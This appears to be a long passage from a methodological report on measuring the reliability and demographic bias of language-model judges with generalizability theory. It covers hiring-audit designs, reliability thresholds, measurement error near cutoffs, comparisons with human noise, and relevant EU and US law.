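The full design provides far more information about some components than others. It estimates the run variance with 28,800 degrees of freedom, but the main effect of context with only three. Kishore's estimate of the main effect of wording, based on four wordings, was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. The employer should expect similar uncertainty about the main effect of its four contexts, and therefore about Φ.

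Eρ² depends on which applications are in the study, though not on that main effect. With 60 applications whose quality is roughly normally distributed, a signal variance estimated at 1.00 has a 95% interval from about 0.72 to 1.49. With a relative error variance of 0.36, that interval gives an Eρ² between 0.67 and 0.81. More runs of the same applications would not narrow that range.

A pilot is a sensible first step. It could use 30 applications, three wordings, two contexts, two names per group and two runs. This takes 1,440 requests, a thirtieth of the full number, and uses the same numbers of applications and wordings as the Messing pilot described earlier. It should show which interactions with the case are large, whether scores bunch at the top of the scale, and how often the model returns unusable answers. It has too few contexts and names to estimate their main effects.

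The main study can then use a *balanced incomplete design*, in which each application is judged under only some of the conditions, but every pair of conditions shares the same number of applications. With wordings A to F, this can be done with ten sets of three: ABC, ABD, ACE, ADF, AEF, BCF, BDE, BEF, CDE and CDF. Each wording appears in five sets, and each pair of wordings appears together in two. If six applications are assigned to each set, each wording is used for 30 applications and each pair of wordings shares 12.

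Five names form ten pairs, so the employer can assign names in the same way, with six applications for each pair in each group. The six applications that share a set of wordings should get different pairs of names, because otherwise the effects of wordings and names would be hard to separate.

Each application now takes 48 requests (three wordings × four contexts × two groups × two names per group), or 2,880 for all 60 applications. Repeating a quarter of the requests to measure the run variance brings the total to 3,600, a twelfth of the original number. The main effects of wording and context are estimated almost as well as before, since their precision depends mainly on the number of wordings and contexts, but the interactions are estimated less well. With 240 applications, the design would take 14,400 requests and narrow the range for Eρ² to about 0.70 to 0.77.

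Using more names would not require more requests, because each application would still appear under only two names from each group. With the invented figures, using 20 names per group instead of five would cut the standard error of the gap from about 0.07 to 0.04. A real gap of 0.10 would still go undetected about a third of the time.

Each application must appear equally often under both groups' names. Vohra and Ravikiran found a false gap because their schedule didn't meet this requirement. The step at which the schedule moved through the names shared a common factor with the number of applications, so each application was paired with only some of the names. The gap disappeared when they gave every application the same number of names from each group.

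For their rankings, they used *Graeco-Latin squares*, which balance several features at once. In four rankings of four applicants, each race can appear once in every list position and once at every quality level, and each quality level once in every position. This takes 16 places instead of the 64 needed to cover every combination of race, position and quality, but a design this small cannot separate the interactions between these features from their main effects.

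Exact balance may not matter much if the employer only wants an average. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, measured how often models endorsed 200 stereotypes under 360 instructions of 18 kinds. They then simulated studies with only 200 answers per model and compared the results with the full-data average. The average error was 10.6 percentage points when all 200 statements used the same instruction, 1.9 points when the answers were spread at random over all statements and instructions, and 1.75 points when they were balanced over the 18 kinds. But a G-study needs the overlap that a balanced design guarantees. A random sample this small includes most statements only once or twice, if at all, so it is a poor basis for separating a statement's effect from the instruction's.

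The employer could also save money by starting from one baseline and changing a single facet at a time. This needs 18 conditions per application instead of 240, but it cannot measure interactions. If the baseline had no company description, the employer could miss the kind of gap that Karvonen and Marks found only after adding such a description.

### The analysis and what to report

The lme4 package for R can analyse both the full and the incomplete design. A suitable formula is:

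```
lmer(score ~ group +
  (1|case) + (1|wording) + (1|context) + (1|name) +
  (1|case:wording) + (1|case:context) + (1|case:name) +
  (1|wording:context) + (1|case:group) +
  (1|wording:group) + (1|context:group) +
  (1|case:wording:context:name),
  data = scores, REML = TRUE)
```

The coefficient for `group` is the average gap. Each term in brackets produces a variance component, and a colon marks an interaction. The last term collects the interactions the formula does not list, so the residual contains only variation between runs. If no cell has a repeated run, the employer has to leave this term out. Every name needs its own label, because the software would otherwise treat "name 1" in both groups as the same name. Because group is fixed, half of the `case:group` component also counts as signal.

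Ready-made software may be built for a different design. *The Generalizability-Theory Core*, a guide to the R package aiEvalR, analyses simulated scores for 20 cases, three prompts, two models and two runs. In the simulation, all first runs share one effect and all second runs share another. That is reasonable if each run is a batch collected on a particular day, but not for the employer's runs, which are nested in cells.

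Kishore provides a reporting checklist for studies of this kind. Adapted to the employer's study, it would include:

- **Universe:** the full text of all wordings and contexts, the names, the scoring criteria, and how the researchers checked that the wordings were equivalent.
- **Levels:** the number of levels of each facet, which facets are fixed and why, and which applications went through which conditions.
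- **Model version and dates:** the exact version, the provider, the temperature and other settings, and the dates of the first and last requests.
- **Failed outputs:** the rule for extracting scores, the number of unusable answers in each group and under each wording, and what the researchers did with them.
- **Estimates:** every variance component with its interval, including those estimated at zero, and the estimation method.
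- **Reliability:** Eρ² and Φ for the number of requests the employer will actually use per application.
- **Group gap:** its size in points, with an interval, in each context as well as on average.
- **Accuracy:** agreement with human scores and tests for biases such as a preference for long answers.

Intervals are especially important when a facet has few levels. Messing found that with about three wordings, ordinary 95% intervals for an average score cover the true value only 80% to 90% of the time. A *parametric bootstrap*, which simulates new data from the fitted model many times and repeats the analysis, raises coverage to about 95%.

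How researchers treat failed outputs can change a result considerably. In Keita and colleagues' second experiment, a length limit cut off 229 of one model's answers after the salary but before the explanation ended. The researchers accepted these salaries even though the answers broke their original rule. With them included, the model's estimates in the role of a senior expert were $1,731 higher with male names and pronouns. The difference was $2,335 on the 254 of 300 résumés whose answers all met the original rule.

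Their main study also shows why it matters when answers are collected. DeepSeek's answers for Arab women came from a second round of requests, so a difference between them and other groups could partly reflect a change in the model or its settings. The researchers marked these results and repeated their salary analysis without them.

### The closest published studies

Seven searches of arXiv and PubMed found no published study that crosses wording, context, demographic cue and run for the same decisions. The searches did not cover other databases, so such a study may exist elsewhere. Three studies come close:

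| Study | Cases | Wording | Context | Cue | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 12 applications in each of three fields | Two paraphrases, hiring only | Position in a list | 40 names | None |
| Keita and colleagues | 2,484 résumés | Three salary instructions and two recruiter roles | Not varied | Names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptions | One model, eight résumés |
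| Li and colleagues | 24 nursing tasks | One | Order of two candidates | "Male" or "female" | Three |

Keita and colleagues' study is by far the largest, with about 1.5 million planned requests, but its instructions are not paraphrases of each other. One tells the model to base the salary on the name only, and another on the entire profile. The salary gap between men and women was larger with the first instruction in eight of ten combinations of model and role. In a G-study, these would be different questions, so the difference between their answers would not count as error.

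*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, measures demographic gaps and the stability of repeated scores in separate analyses. It therefore does not estimate the effects of names and runs together in a single model of the scores.

Vohra and Ravikiran's study comes closest to a complete design, but they acknowledge that their limits on the size of the gaps do not account for variation between runs. Their 12 hiring applications and 40 names make 480 combinations. Crossing these with three wordings, two contexts and three runs would take 8,640 requests per model, about a fifth of the 40,726 they sent in total. Messing's 50,760 safety judgments cost about $12, so cost alone is unlikely to explain why such a study is missing.

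## How much reliability a consequential judgment needs

In the invented hiring study, a single request has a generalizability coefficient of 0.74, and the employer must decide whether that is high enough. Researchers usually compare such coefficients with a threshold of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 or 0.95. All four thresholds appear in one passage of Jum Nunnally's 1978 textbook *Psychometric Theory*, where each applies to a different use.

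### The origin of the usual thresholds

Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, compared Nunnally's passage with how later researchers interpreted it. Nunnally considered 0.70 enough in the early stages of research, when a rough measure saves time, and recommended 0.80 for basic research, which compares averages and correlations. When important decisions depend on one person's exact score, Nunnally wanted at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95, and wrote that "it is frightening to think that any measurement error is permitted".

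Basic research can tolerate more error because random error weakens a correlation by a predictable amount. The expected correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If both measures have a reliability of 0.80, a true correlation of 0.50 appears as 0.40. Researchers can allow for this, but doing so doesn't help an applicant who loses a job because of a random error.

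Lance and colleagues searched 11 journals from 2000 to 2004 and found 40 articles that cited Nunnally for the 0.70 reliability threshold. Only four concerned early research or the development of a new scale. Another 26 used the threshold in basic or applied research, for which Nunnally had recommended 0.80 or more.

Nunnally's passage also does not specify how to estimate reliability. A coefficient of 0.90 therefore seems to meet the standard whether it is calculated between runs of one wording or over wordings, contexts and names, although the first calculation ignores most sources of error. *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) calls it misguided to treat 0.80 or 0.90 as proof that a test measures individuals precisely. To judge that precision, researchers need the size of the error in points.

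The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, set no minimum coefficient. They call for more precision as the consequences grow, particularly if a decision is hard to reverse. Less may be enough if other information will confirm the decision or if someone can easily correct a mistake. The *Standards* recommend that test developers state which sources of error a coefficient covers and report the measurement error in score points near each cut score. For pass-or-fail decisions, developers should also estimate how many people would get the same result if the whole procedure were repeated.

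### From a coefficient to changed decisions

Suppose an employer interviews the upper half of the applicants, and scores everyone twice under conditions that are equally acceptable. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the two sets have a correlation of ρ, the share of applicants whose result changes is

arccos(ρ) / π

The formula can be explained geometrically by treating each applicant as a random point on a plane and the two scores as the point's positions along two lines that cross at the average. The angle between the lines is arccos(ρ), so perfectly correlated scores share one line. An applicant is above average on one score and below average on the other only if the point lies in one of two opposite wedges. Each wedge has the same angle as the lines, so together they cover arccos(ρ)/π of the circle.

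Numerical integration gives the equivalent figures for an employer who interviews only the top 10%:

| Reliability | Results that change, top half chosen | Results that change, top 10% chosen | Chosen applicants who would miss out the second time, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 25% | 11% | 53% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 9% | 44% |
| 0.90 | 14% | 6% | 31% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 4% | 22% |

With a stricter cutoff, fewer results change overall, because most applicants score far below it. But the chosen applicants are a small group, and many of them score close to the cutoff. Even at Nunnally's preferred reliability of 0.95, more than a fifth of those chosen would lose their place if the employer scored everyone again.

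These figures describe how often two measurements disagree, and either one may be wrong. A single measurement is wrong less often than two disagree. Its correlation with the universe score, the average over all admissible conditions, is the square root of the reliability. With the cut at the median, a single measurement places about 15% of applicants on the wrong side of the cut, judged by their universe scores, when reliability is 0.80, and about 10% when it is 0.90.

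In the invented employer study, comparing runs gave a coefficient of 0.91, which implies that about 13% of results would change. When wording, context and name can also vary, the coefficient falls to 0.74 and the share rises to 24%. If the employer uses a fixed pass mark at the average instead of choosing the top half, differences in harshness also matter, and the dependability coefficient of 0.69 implies that 26% of results would change on average.

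An employer can also start from the share of results it is willing to see change. To keep that share at 10% when choosing the top half, it needs a reliability of 0.95. With the invented components, that takes seven requests per application, each with a new wording, context and name. A share of 5% needs a reliability of about 0.988 and 29 requests. Repeating one wording, context and name cannot reach either target, because even an unlimited number of runs would leave about 20% of results open to change.

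### The standard error of measurement and cases near the cut

The *standard error of measurement* is the typical size of the error in one score, in the units of the scale. In classical test theory it equals

SEM = σ(X) √(1 − reliability)

where σ(X) is the standard deviation of the observed scores. At a reliability of 0.90, the standard error is still 32% of that standard deviation, and at 0.95 it is 22%. In generalizability theory, it is the square root of the relative or absolute error variance.

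The employer's absolute error variance for one request is 0.45, so the standard error is about 0.67 points on the scale from 0 to 10. If the employer counted only the variation between runs, the standard error would appear to be 0.35 points.

An error of 0.67 points matters more for applicants near the pass mark. Suppose the average score and the pass mark are both 7. An applicant who scores 7.2 has about a 44% chance of falling below 7 when the employer repeats the measurement under new conditions. The chance is 21% for an applicant who scores 8 and 6% for one who scores 9. These calculations allow for regression to the mean. A high score is more likely to contain a lucky error than an unlucky one, so the expected second score is closer to the average.

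The employer can therefore get more from a fixed budget by spending it unevenly. One request may be enough to reject an applicant who scores 3, while applicants who score near 7 should get several more requests under different conditions or a human reader. This saves money only if the first score includes no large error that every later request would share.

The standard error can also vary along the scale. For example, suppose a score counts how many of ten independent yes-or-no criteria an essay meets. If each verdict has a 50% chance of being "yes", the total has a standard error of 1.6 points, but if each has a 90% chance, the standard error is 0.9 points. An average over the whole scale would understate the error at a pass mark of five, which is why the *Standards* call for the standard error near the pass mark.

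### The same error rate with reliabilities from 0.01 to 0.68

A judging model's reliability depends on the cases it judges, so users cannot assume that an estimate from one set of cases applies to another. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Louis Yiven Zhu shows how large this effect can be, using answers whose correct verdicts are known.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and each answer contained a random selection of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each claim was present. Of the 210 outputs, 180 contained ten usable verdicts, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong. Nearly all the mistakes were lenient. The model accepted 10.4% of the absent claims and rejected 0.1% of the present ones.

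Zhu then calculated KR-20, a common reliability coefficient for tests made up of yes-or-no items. With *K* items, it is

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × [1 − Σp(1 − p) / s²]

where *p* is the share of "yes" verdicts on an item and *s*² is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is high when answers that contain one claim also tend to contain the others. It was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. Someone who took 0.52 as evidence of an unreliable judge would have to say the same of a judge that never made a mistake.

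The near-perfect match is partly a coincidence. Independent errors would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but the model's errors clustered in particular questions and answers, which raised it again. With only 13 questions in the final analysis, the 95% interval for the difference between the two coefficients runs from −0.073 to 0.074. However closely the coefficients match, the data come from one model with one wording, so they contain no separate component for the judge, and its errors merge with the differences between answers and claims.

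In a simulation, Zhu kept the error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in completeness. KR-20 averaged 0.01 when every answer had the same 50% chance of containing each claim, and 0.68 when that chance ranged from 10% to 90% between answers. A judge with a 20% error rate also got almost the same coefficient (0.457) as one with a 10% error rate (0.451), because it judged a more varied set of answers.

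Thresholds are therefore risky even in studies that vary the wording. L. Y. Zhu criticises a study in which Choi and colleagues treat models as unfit to judge if their reliability is under 0.7. A model that fails this threshold might pass if it judged a more varied set of answers.

For the employer in the hiring example, a coefficient estimated from a set that includes many hopeless applications will overstate how reliably the model distinguishes among finalists. The standard error usually transfers better because it excludes the differences between cases, but it can also change if the new cases are harder to judge.

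### A dependability index that resembles an accuracy rate

Generalizability theory has an index for decisions at a particular pass mark λ:

Φ(λ) = [σ²(c) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(c) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)]

The index Φ(λ) adds the squared distance between the average score μ and the pass mark λ to the signal. It rises as the pass mark moves away from the average, because errors become smaller relative to the typical distance between scores and the pass mark. With the variance components invented for the employer example, Φ(λ) is 0.69 if the pass mark equals the average and 0.92 if it is two points away.

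When Φ(λ) is 0.69, about 81% of the employer's decisions would match those based on universe scores, if scores are normally distributed and the pass mark is the average score. The two figures differ because Φ(λ) is a ratio of squared distances, not the share of decisions that are correct.

Zhu's data show the difference at four pass marks. The last column gives the index for the correct verdicts, which by definition have an accuracy of 1:

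| Claims needed to pass | Model's accuracy | Φ(λ), model's verdicts | Φ(λ), correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.676 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.516 | 0.541 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.608 | 0.673 |

The index is low even without judging errors because this analysis treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger set. Different answers might have scored well on another checklist. The Livingston–Lewis method, which estimates the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions from a single set of scores, treats the claims in the same way. Its accuracy estimate for the correct verdicts was only 0.78 at a pass mark of five. That estimate is appropriate for a school that wants to know whether a pass would survive a new checklist, but not for an auditor who wants to know whether the model applied the existing one correctly.

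L. Y. Zhu recommends calculating every coefficient for the correct verdicts as well as the model's, and reporting how often the model wrongly accepts claims and how often it wrongly rejects them. Failed outputs also need to be included, because accuracy at a pass mark of five falls from 0.928 to 0.795 if the 30 answers without usable verdicts count as errors.

### How much people disagree

Human judgment is the obvious standard of comparison, and it is often very inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an audit at an insurance company in which underwriters independently set premiums for the same risks and claims adjusters independently estimated the cost of the same claims. The median difference between two underwriters' premiums was 55% of their average, and the median difference between two adjusters' estimates was 43%, whereas executives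 had expected about 10%.

If two underwriters differ by 55%, one might quote $10,000 and the other $17,600. With the 10% difference the executives expected, the second quote would have been about $11,050. Variance grows with the square of the difference, so the variance between underwriters was roughly 30 times what the executives had assumed.

These percentages are not reliability coefficients. Underwriters at a company that insures everything from corner shops to oil refineries could disagree by 55% on a typical case and still rank the cases in nearly the same order.

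Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three parts, which correspond closely to the variance components of a design with cases, judges and repetitions:

| Type of noise | Example | Variance component |
|---|---|---|
| Level | One judge is harsher than another in general | σ²(m) |
| Stable pattern | One judge is unusually harsh on fraud, another on theft | σ²(cm) |
| Occasion | The same judge would decide the same case differently on another day | σ²(r) |

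Here *m* stands for the human judge instead of the judging model. Kahneman and colleagues call the error that remains in the average of all judges "bias", and a G-study cannot detect it.

They apply this division to a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges proposed sentences for 16 hypothetical cases. The average prison term was 7.0 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of 3.8 years on the same case. Level noise and pattern noise each had a standard deviation of 2.4 years, so each accounted for half the noise variance. Each judge sentenced each case only once, so the figure for pattern noise includes occasion noise.

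Real decisions vary widely too. In *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum decisions, Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. The judges heard different cases, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Sending the same papers to two committees directly tests the reliability of peer review. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, discusses two such experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021. The committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.59. For a single reviewer, Arbuzov cites a pooled reliability of 0.34 from earlier research.

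A fair comparison between people and models must include the same sources of error for both. Two underwriters differ in level, pattern and occasion, whereas two runs of one model differ only in occasion. Two underwriters should therefore be compared with two models, or two wordings, that the company might equally well have chosen. By that comparison, models do not always do better than people. On the Chinese exam described earlier, the coefficient was 0.71 for the models and 0.81 for the human markers. In Sunkavalli's study, the best model came closer to the first marker's scores than a second trained marker did on only one of four essay sets.

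### Whether human-level consistency is enough

One argument for accepting human-level consistency is that people would otherwise make the judgments. If two underwriters typically differ by 55%, a system whose acceptable versions differ by 20% would treat customers more equally. Rejecting the system because its reliability is below 0.90 would leave customers with the underwriters. A company can also test a model far more thoroughly than its staff. The employer's design sends every application to the model under 240 conditions, while a person who saw the same application that many times would remember it.

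Errors that repeat are also easier to find and correct. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes AI agents that always fail on the same tasks from agents that fail on different ones each time. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, developers can identify and fix the failures, or send those tasks to a person.

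The argument for a higher standard is that a single model turns level and pattern noise into errors that every decision shares, rather than removing it. Suppose a court replaced its many judges with one of them, chosen at random. Two defendants with identical cases would get more similar sentences. But the expected squared error for each defendant would not change, because the chosen judge would be as harsh as before and have the same preferences.

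Level noise would have a much larger effect on the whole population if one judge decided every case. With 100 judges who each decide an equal share of the cases, level noise of 2.4 years would typically move the average sentence by only about 0.24 years. With one judge, it would typically move everyone's sentence by 2.4 years in the same direction.

Shared errors also make it less useful for a rejected applicant to apply elsewhere. If five employers use independent judges who each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant, all five will reject about one good applicant in 3,000. If they all use the same model, with the same error rate, and its errors come from a stable preference, all five will reject one in five.

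Nor can an employer count on a large panel to remove a shared error. In Arbuzov's model, a panel of *k* judges whose individual biases have a correlation of ρ removes bias as well as

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges would. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 are worth only 1.1. Their independent noise still falls to 29% of one judge's, so the panel's scores look much more precise while its bias hardly changes. Arbuzov chose the correlation of 0.9 as an illustration, and real panels of models may share less.

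Human-level consistency is therefore a reasonable minimum when a person checks each result, or when the applicant can easily get an independent second opinion. It is too low when one model makes the final decision about everyone. In its comment, Princeton University similarly says that 90% accuracy may be good enough for an agent that assists a person but not for one that acts alone. It recommends the approach used in aviation, where the required reliability depends on the consequences of a failure.

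A reliability requirement for a judging model would be more useful if it limited how often decisions near the cutoff change, rather than setting a single coefficient. It would also need a separate limit on consistent errors, because a model that rejects the same qualified applicants every time would satisfy any requirement that covers only consistency.

### What the law requires

Neither the EU's AI Act nor US employment discrimination law sets a minimum reliability coefficient or a maximum share of decisions that may change when the judgment is repeated.

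The AI Act comes closer to requiring consistency. Its text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must declare in the system's instructions how accurate it is and which measures of accuracy they used. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Many systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or mark exams count as high-risk.

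The requirement to perform consistently concerns accuracy and robustness over time, not whether each person would get the same verdict twice. A system could be right about 85% of applicants every month and still make its mistakes on different applicants in each run. The rule on inconsistencies might cover that case, but it does not specify how much variation is too much. The article requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually help define "appropriate" more precisely.

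These obligations do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employment practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer cannot justify it as job-related and necessary for the business. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, contain a rule of thumb for detecting it. Agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

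The four-fifths rule sets a threshold for the ratio of selection rates between groups, not for reliability. Choosing applicants by lottery would have a reliability of zero and still select about the same share of every group. A real gap between groups can also pass the rule. In the earlier shortlisting example, selection rates of 10.7% and 9.3% have a ratio of 0.87, above the 0.8 threshold.

Reliability matters indirectly when an employer has to justify its method, because random error limits how well a score can predict job performance. The correlation between the two cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. With the coefficient of 0.49 from the loan table, the highest possible correlation would be 0.70, even if the universe scores predicted performance perfectly. High reliability does not prove that a score is related to the job, since a model could rate applicants' handwriting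 just as consistently.

The future of the guidelines is uncertain. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in a legal opinion that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its interpretive rules in the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027.

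The statute still contains the disparate-impact provisions. The law firm Constangy advises employers in *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) to keep monitoring their selection rates because liability will outlast the guidelines. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former EEOC leaders also dispute the Justice Department's position that selection procedures are "presumptively job-related", which would leave employers with much less to prove. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the law should judge an AI system, like any other screening device, by whether it measures what the job requires.

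## Where the method fits language models badly

Psychologists developed generalizability theory with human examiners in mind. It assumes that the conditions in a study represent a larger set, that the study is big enough to estimate every variance component, that scores lie on a scale with equal intervals, and that whatever the scores measure stays the same throughout. All of these assumptions are harder to meet with language models. A narrower claim or a different statistical model solves some of the problems, but the rest require outside evidence.

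### No list of acceptable wordings or models

In the theory's simplest design, the investigator draws the conditions at random from the universe. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), slides from an American educational measurement association, describes test items as "an independent random sample". Brennan also assumes that the universe is very large, in theory approaching infinity.

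No one has a list of acceptable wordings to draw from, so researchers write a few themselves or ask a model to paraphrase one. The choice of judging models is even narrower, because a few companies make most of the capable ones and train them on overlapping text. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* nevertheless treats its seven models as representative of a larger universe of raters. Messing, by contrast, says there is "no meaningful population to sample from".

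The usual defence for wordings is exchangeability, which requires only that other acceptable wordings could have replaced the ones in the study. Messing tested how much a violation matters by simulating wordings that differed up to eightfold in quality, and the D-study's predictions were off by less than 2%. This suggests that unequal quality does little harm, but a simulation cannot show whether five machine paraphrases resemble the instructions that other people would write. A bank could make exchangeability more credible by asking ten employees to each write an instruction independently from the same criteria. The ten instructions would then be a reasonable sample from a universe defined as the instructions its staff would write.

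There is no comparable procedure for models, and the choice of panel can change the results a great deal. In Messing's safety test, the share of variance due to the interaction between answer and judging model ranged from 24% to 61% across three panels of models. The figure from one panel can therefore be a poor guide to the figure from another.

The simplest solution is to treat the models as fixed and make no claim about others. A bank that has approved six models, and will only ever use those six, can also take a position between fixed and random. If it tests *n* of *N* approved models, the interaction between case and model contributes

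σ²(cm) × (1/n − 1/N)

to the relative error. With an infinite universe, 1/N is zero and the formula gives the usual σ²(cm)/n. If the bank tests all six, the contribution is zero, as it is for a fixed facet. In Kishore's simulated design with four wordings, three models and one run, drawing the three models at random from a list of six would give a generalizability coefficient of about 0.95, between the 0.93 for random models and the 0.98 for fixed ones.

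*Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (Gui, 2026) also uses a list of this kind. Gui combined six text encoders, which turn an essay into numbers, with four kinds of scoring head, which turn those numbers into a mark. The resulting 24 systems marked two English exam essays from each of 300 candidates. Because the list is finite, Gui could compare the D-study's predictions with the dependability of actual combinations of systems. The overall dependability coefficient was about 0.76. All 24 systems came from the same development process, and Gui did not vary the random seed used in training, so the result applies to a developer choosing among these systems, not to essay-marking software in general.

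### What three or four levels can show

A variance component for models depends on how many models there are, however many scores each one gives. If the models' effects follow a normal distribution and the study measures each model's average severity precisely, the 95% interval for the variance is a fixed multiple of the estimate:

| Levels of the facet | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
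| 3 | 0.27 × estimate | 39.5 × estimate |
| 4 | 0.32 × estimate | 13.9 × estimate |
| 6 | 0.39 × estimate | 6.0 × estimate |
| 10 | 0.47 × estimate | 3.3 × estimate |
| 20 | 0.58 × estimate | 2.1 × estimate |

This is why Kishore's interval for differences in harshness between three models ran from 0.020 to 4.136. Such a wide interval is a serious problem when scores are compared with a pass mark. Kishore's dependability coefficient for a single score was 0.67, but it ranges from 0.19 to 0.70 if we put the two ends of the interval into the formula and leave everything else unchanged.

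Rankings are affected less, because they depend on the interaction between request and model instead. The interval for that interaction in the same data was only 0.126 to 0.191, which would put the generalizability coefficient between 0.72 and 0.75. The interval is narrow because there were 120 requests. It holds only if other models would disagree with one another about as much as these three did, and Messing's three panels suggest that they may not.

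More wordings are easy to add, and Kishore recommends six to ten. Even with ten, the interval's upper limit would be about seven times its lower limit. *Decomposing the True Score Variance in Rated Responses to Divergent Thinking-Tasks*, a study of human creativity ratings, recommends at least four or five raters because its estimate of rater variance was unstable with three. But that advice is meant to help the software reach a stable estimate, and an interval based on five raters would still be very wide.

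Wide intervals matter less when a component is tiny. In Messing's ideology ratings, differences in harshness between the five wordings accounted for 0.46% of the variance. With five wordings, the interval's upper limit is 8.3 times the estimate, which is still only about 4% of the variance.

Messing's parametric bootstrap gave an upper limit of only about 1.5% for the same component. This limit is lower partly because the bootstrap treats the estimated variance as the true one when it simulates data. If the original estimate is too low, the simulated studies will also vary too little. The bootstrap also cannot make up for models or wordings missing from the study.

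Replacing a negative estimate with zero can make a component look as if it has been ruled out. *Beyond classical metrics*, which applies generalizability theory to psychophysiological data, points out that restricted maximum likelihood also sets such components to zero, which prevents researchers from deriving standard errors and confidence intervals for them. A bank cannot tell from a zero without an interval whether the wording has no effect or the study was too small to detect one.

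Bayesian estimation avoids this problem and can use what researchers already know about the scale. A variance of 4.136 between models, the upper limit in Kishore's data, would mean a standard deviation of about two points on a scale from 0 to 5. The average scores of two competent models would then typically differ by more than two points, which is hard to believe. The prior assumptions can give such extreme values very little weight. With only three models, though, the result will depend heavily on those assumptions, so researchers should report how it changes under different ones.

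*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends Bayesian models for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It uses *partial pooling*, which pulls each group's estimate towards the average of all groups, most strongly where the group has little data. This helps when an evaluation has few results per task, but much less when there are only three judging models, because the method has only those three from which to estimate how much models differ.

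### Yes-or-no verdicts and uneven error

The formulas treat scores as *interval data*, in which a step from 1 to 2 means as much as a step from 4 to 5. They also use the same between-run variance for every case, a condition that yes-or-no verdicts cannot meet because their variance changes with the probability of a yes. If a model approves an application with probability *p*, the variance between runs is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.06 when *p* is 94%.

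A *linear analysis* codes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1 and then proceeds as usual. A *logistic analysis* works with the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. Suppose one judging model is a unit above average on the log-odds scale and another is a unit below. They would label a borderline case "safe" 73% and 27% of the time, and a case with average log-odds of 4 "safe" 99% and 95% of the time. The models differ by 2 units on the log-odds scale in both cases, but by 46 percentage points in the first and 4 in the second.

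Messing ran both analyses on the safety verdicts, about 94% of which were "safe", and on the choices between two answers in the ideology study. The table shows each source's share of the variance:

| Source | Safety, linear | Safety, logistic | Choice, linear | Choice, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between cases | 22.1% | 7.2% | 16.7% | 33.0% |
| Case × judging model | 44.2% | 87.0% | 37.8% | 37.5% |
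| Case × wording | 4.0% | 2.8% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Runs and unexplained variation | 28.5% | 1.8% | 39.8% | 19.1% |

Messing's conclusion that the ranking of the components is the same in both analyses is too strong. In the safety data, disagreement between models about particular answers is the largest source of variance in both analyses, but variation between runs drops from second place to fourth. In the choice data, variation between runs drops from first place to third.

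The figure of 87% also needs caution. A logistic model fixes the run variance by convention at π²/3, or about 3.29, rather than estimating it. If that is 1.8% of the total, the interaction between answer and judging model has a standard deviation of about 12.6 on the log-odds scale. One standard deviation above an even chance would then mean odds of roughly 300,000 to 1. Each model judged each answer only 120 times, so the data cannot distinguish odds of 300,000 to 1 from odds of 3,000 to 1. When a model gives the same verdict every time, the estimated size of its preference on the log-odds scale depends largely on the assumption that effects are normally distributed.

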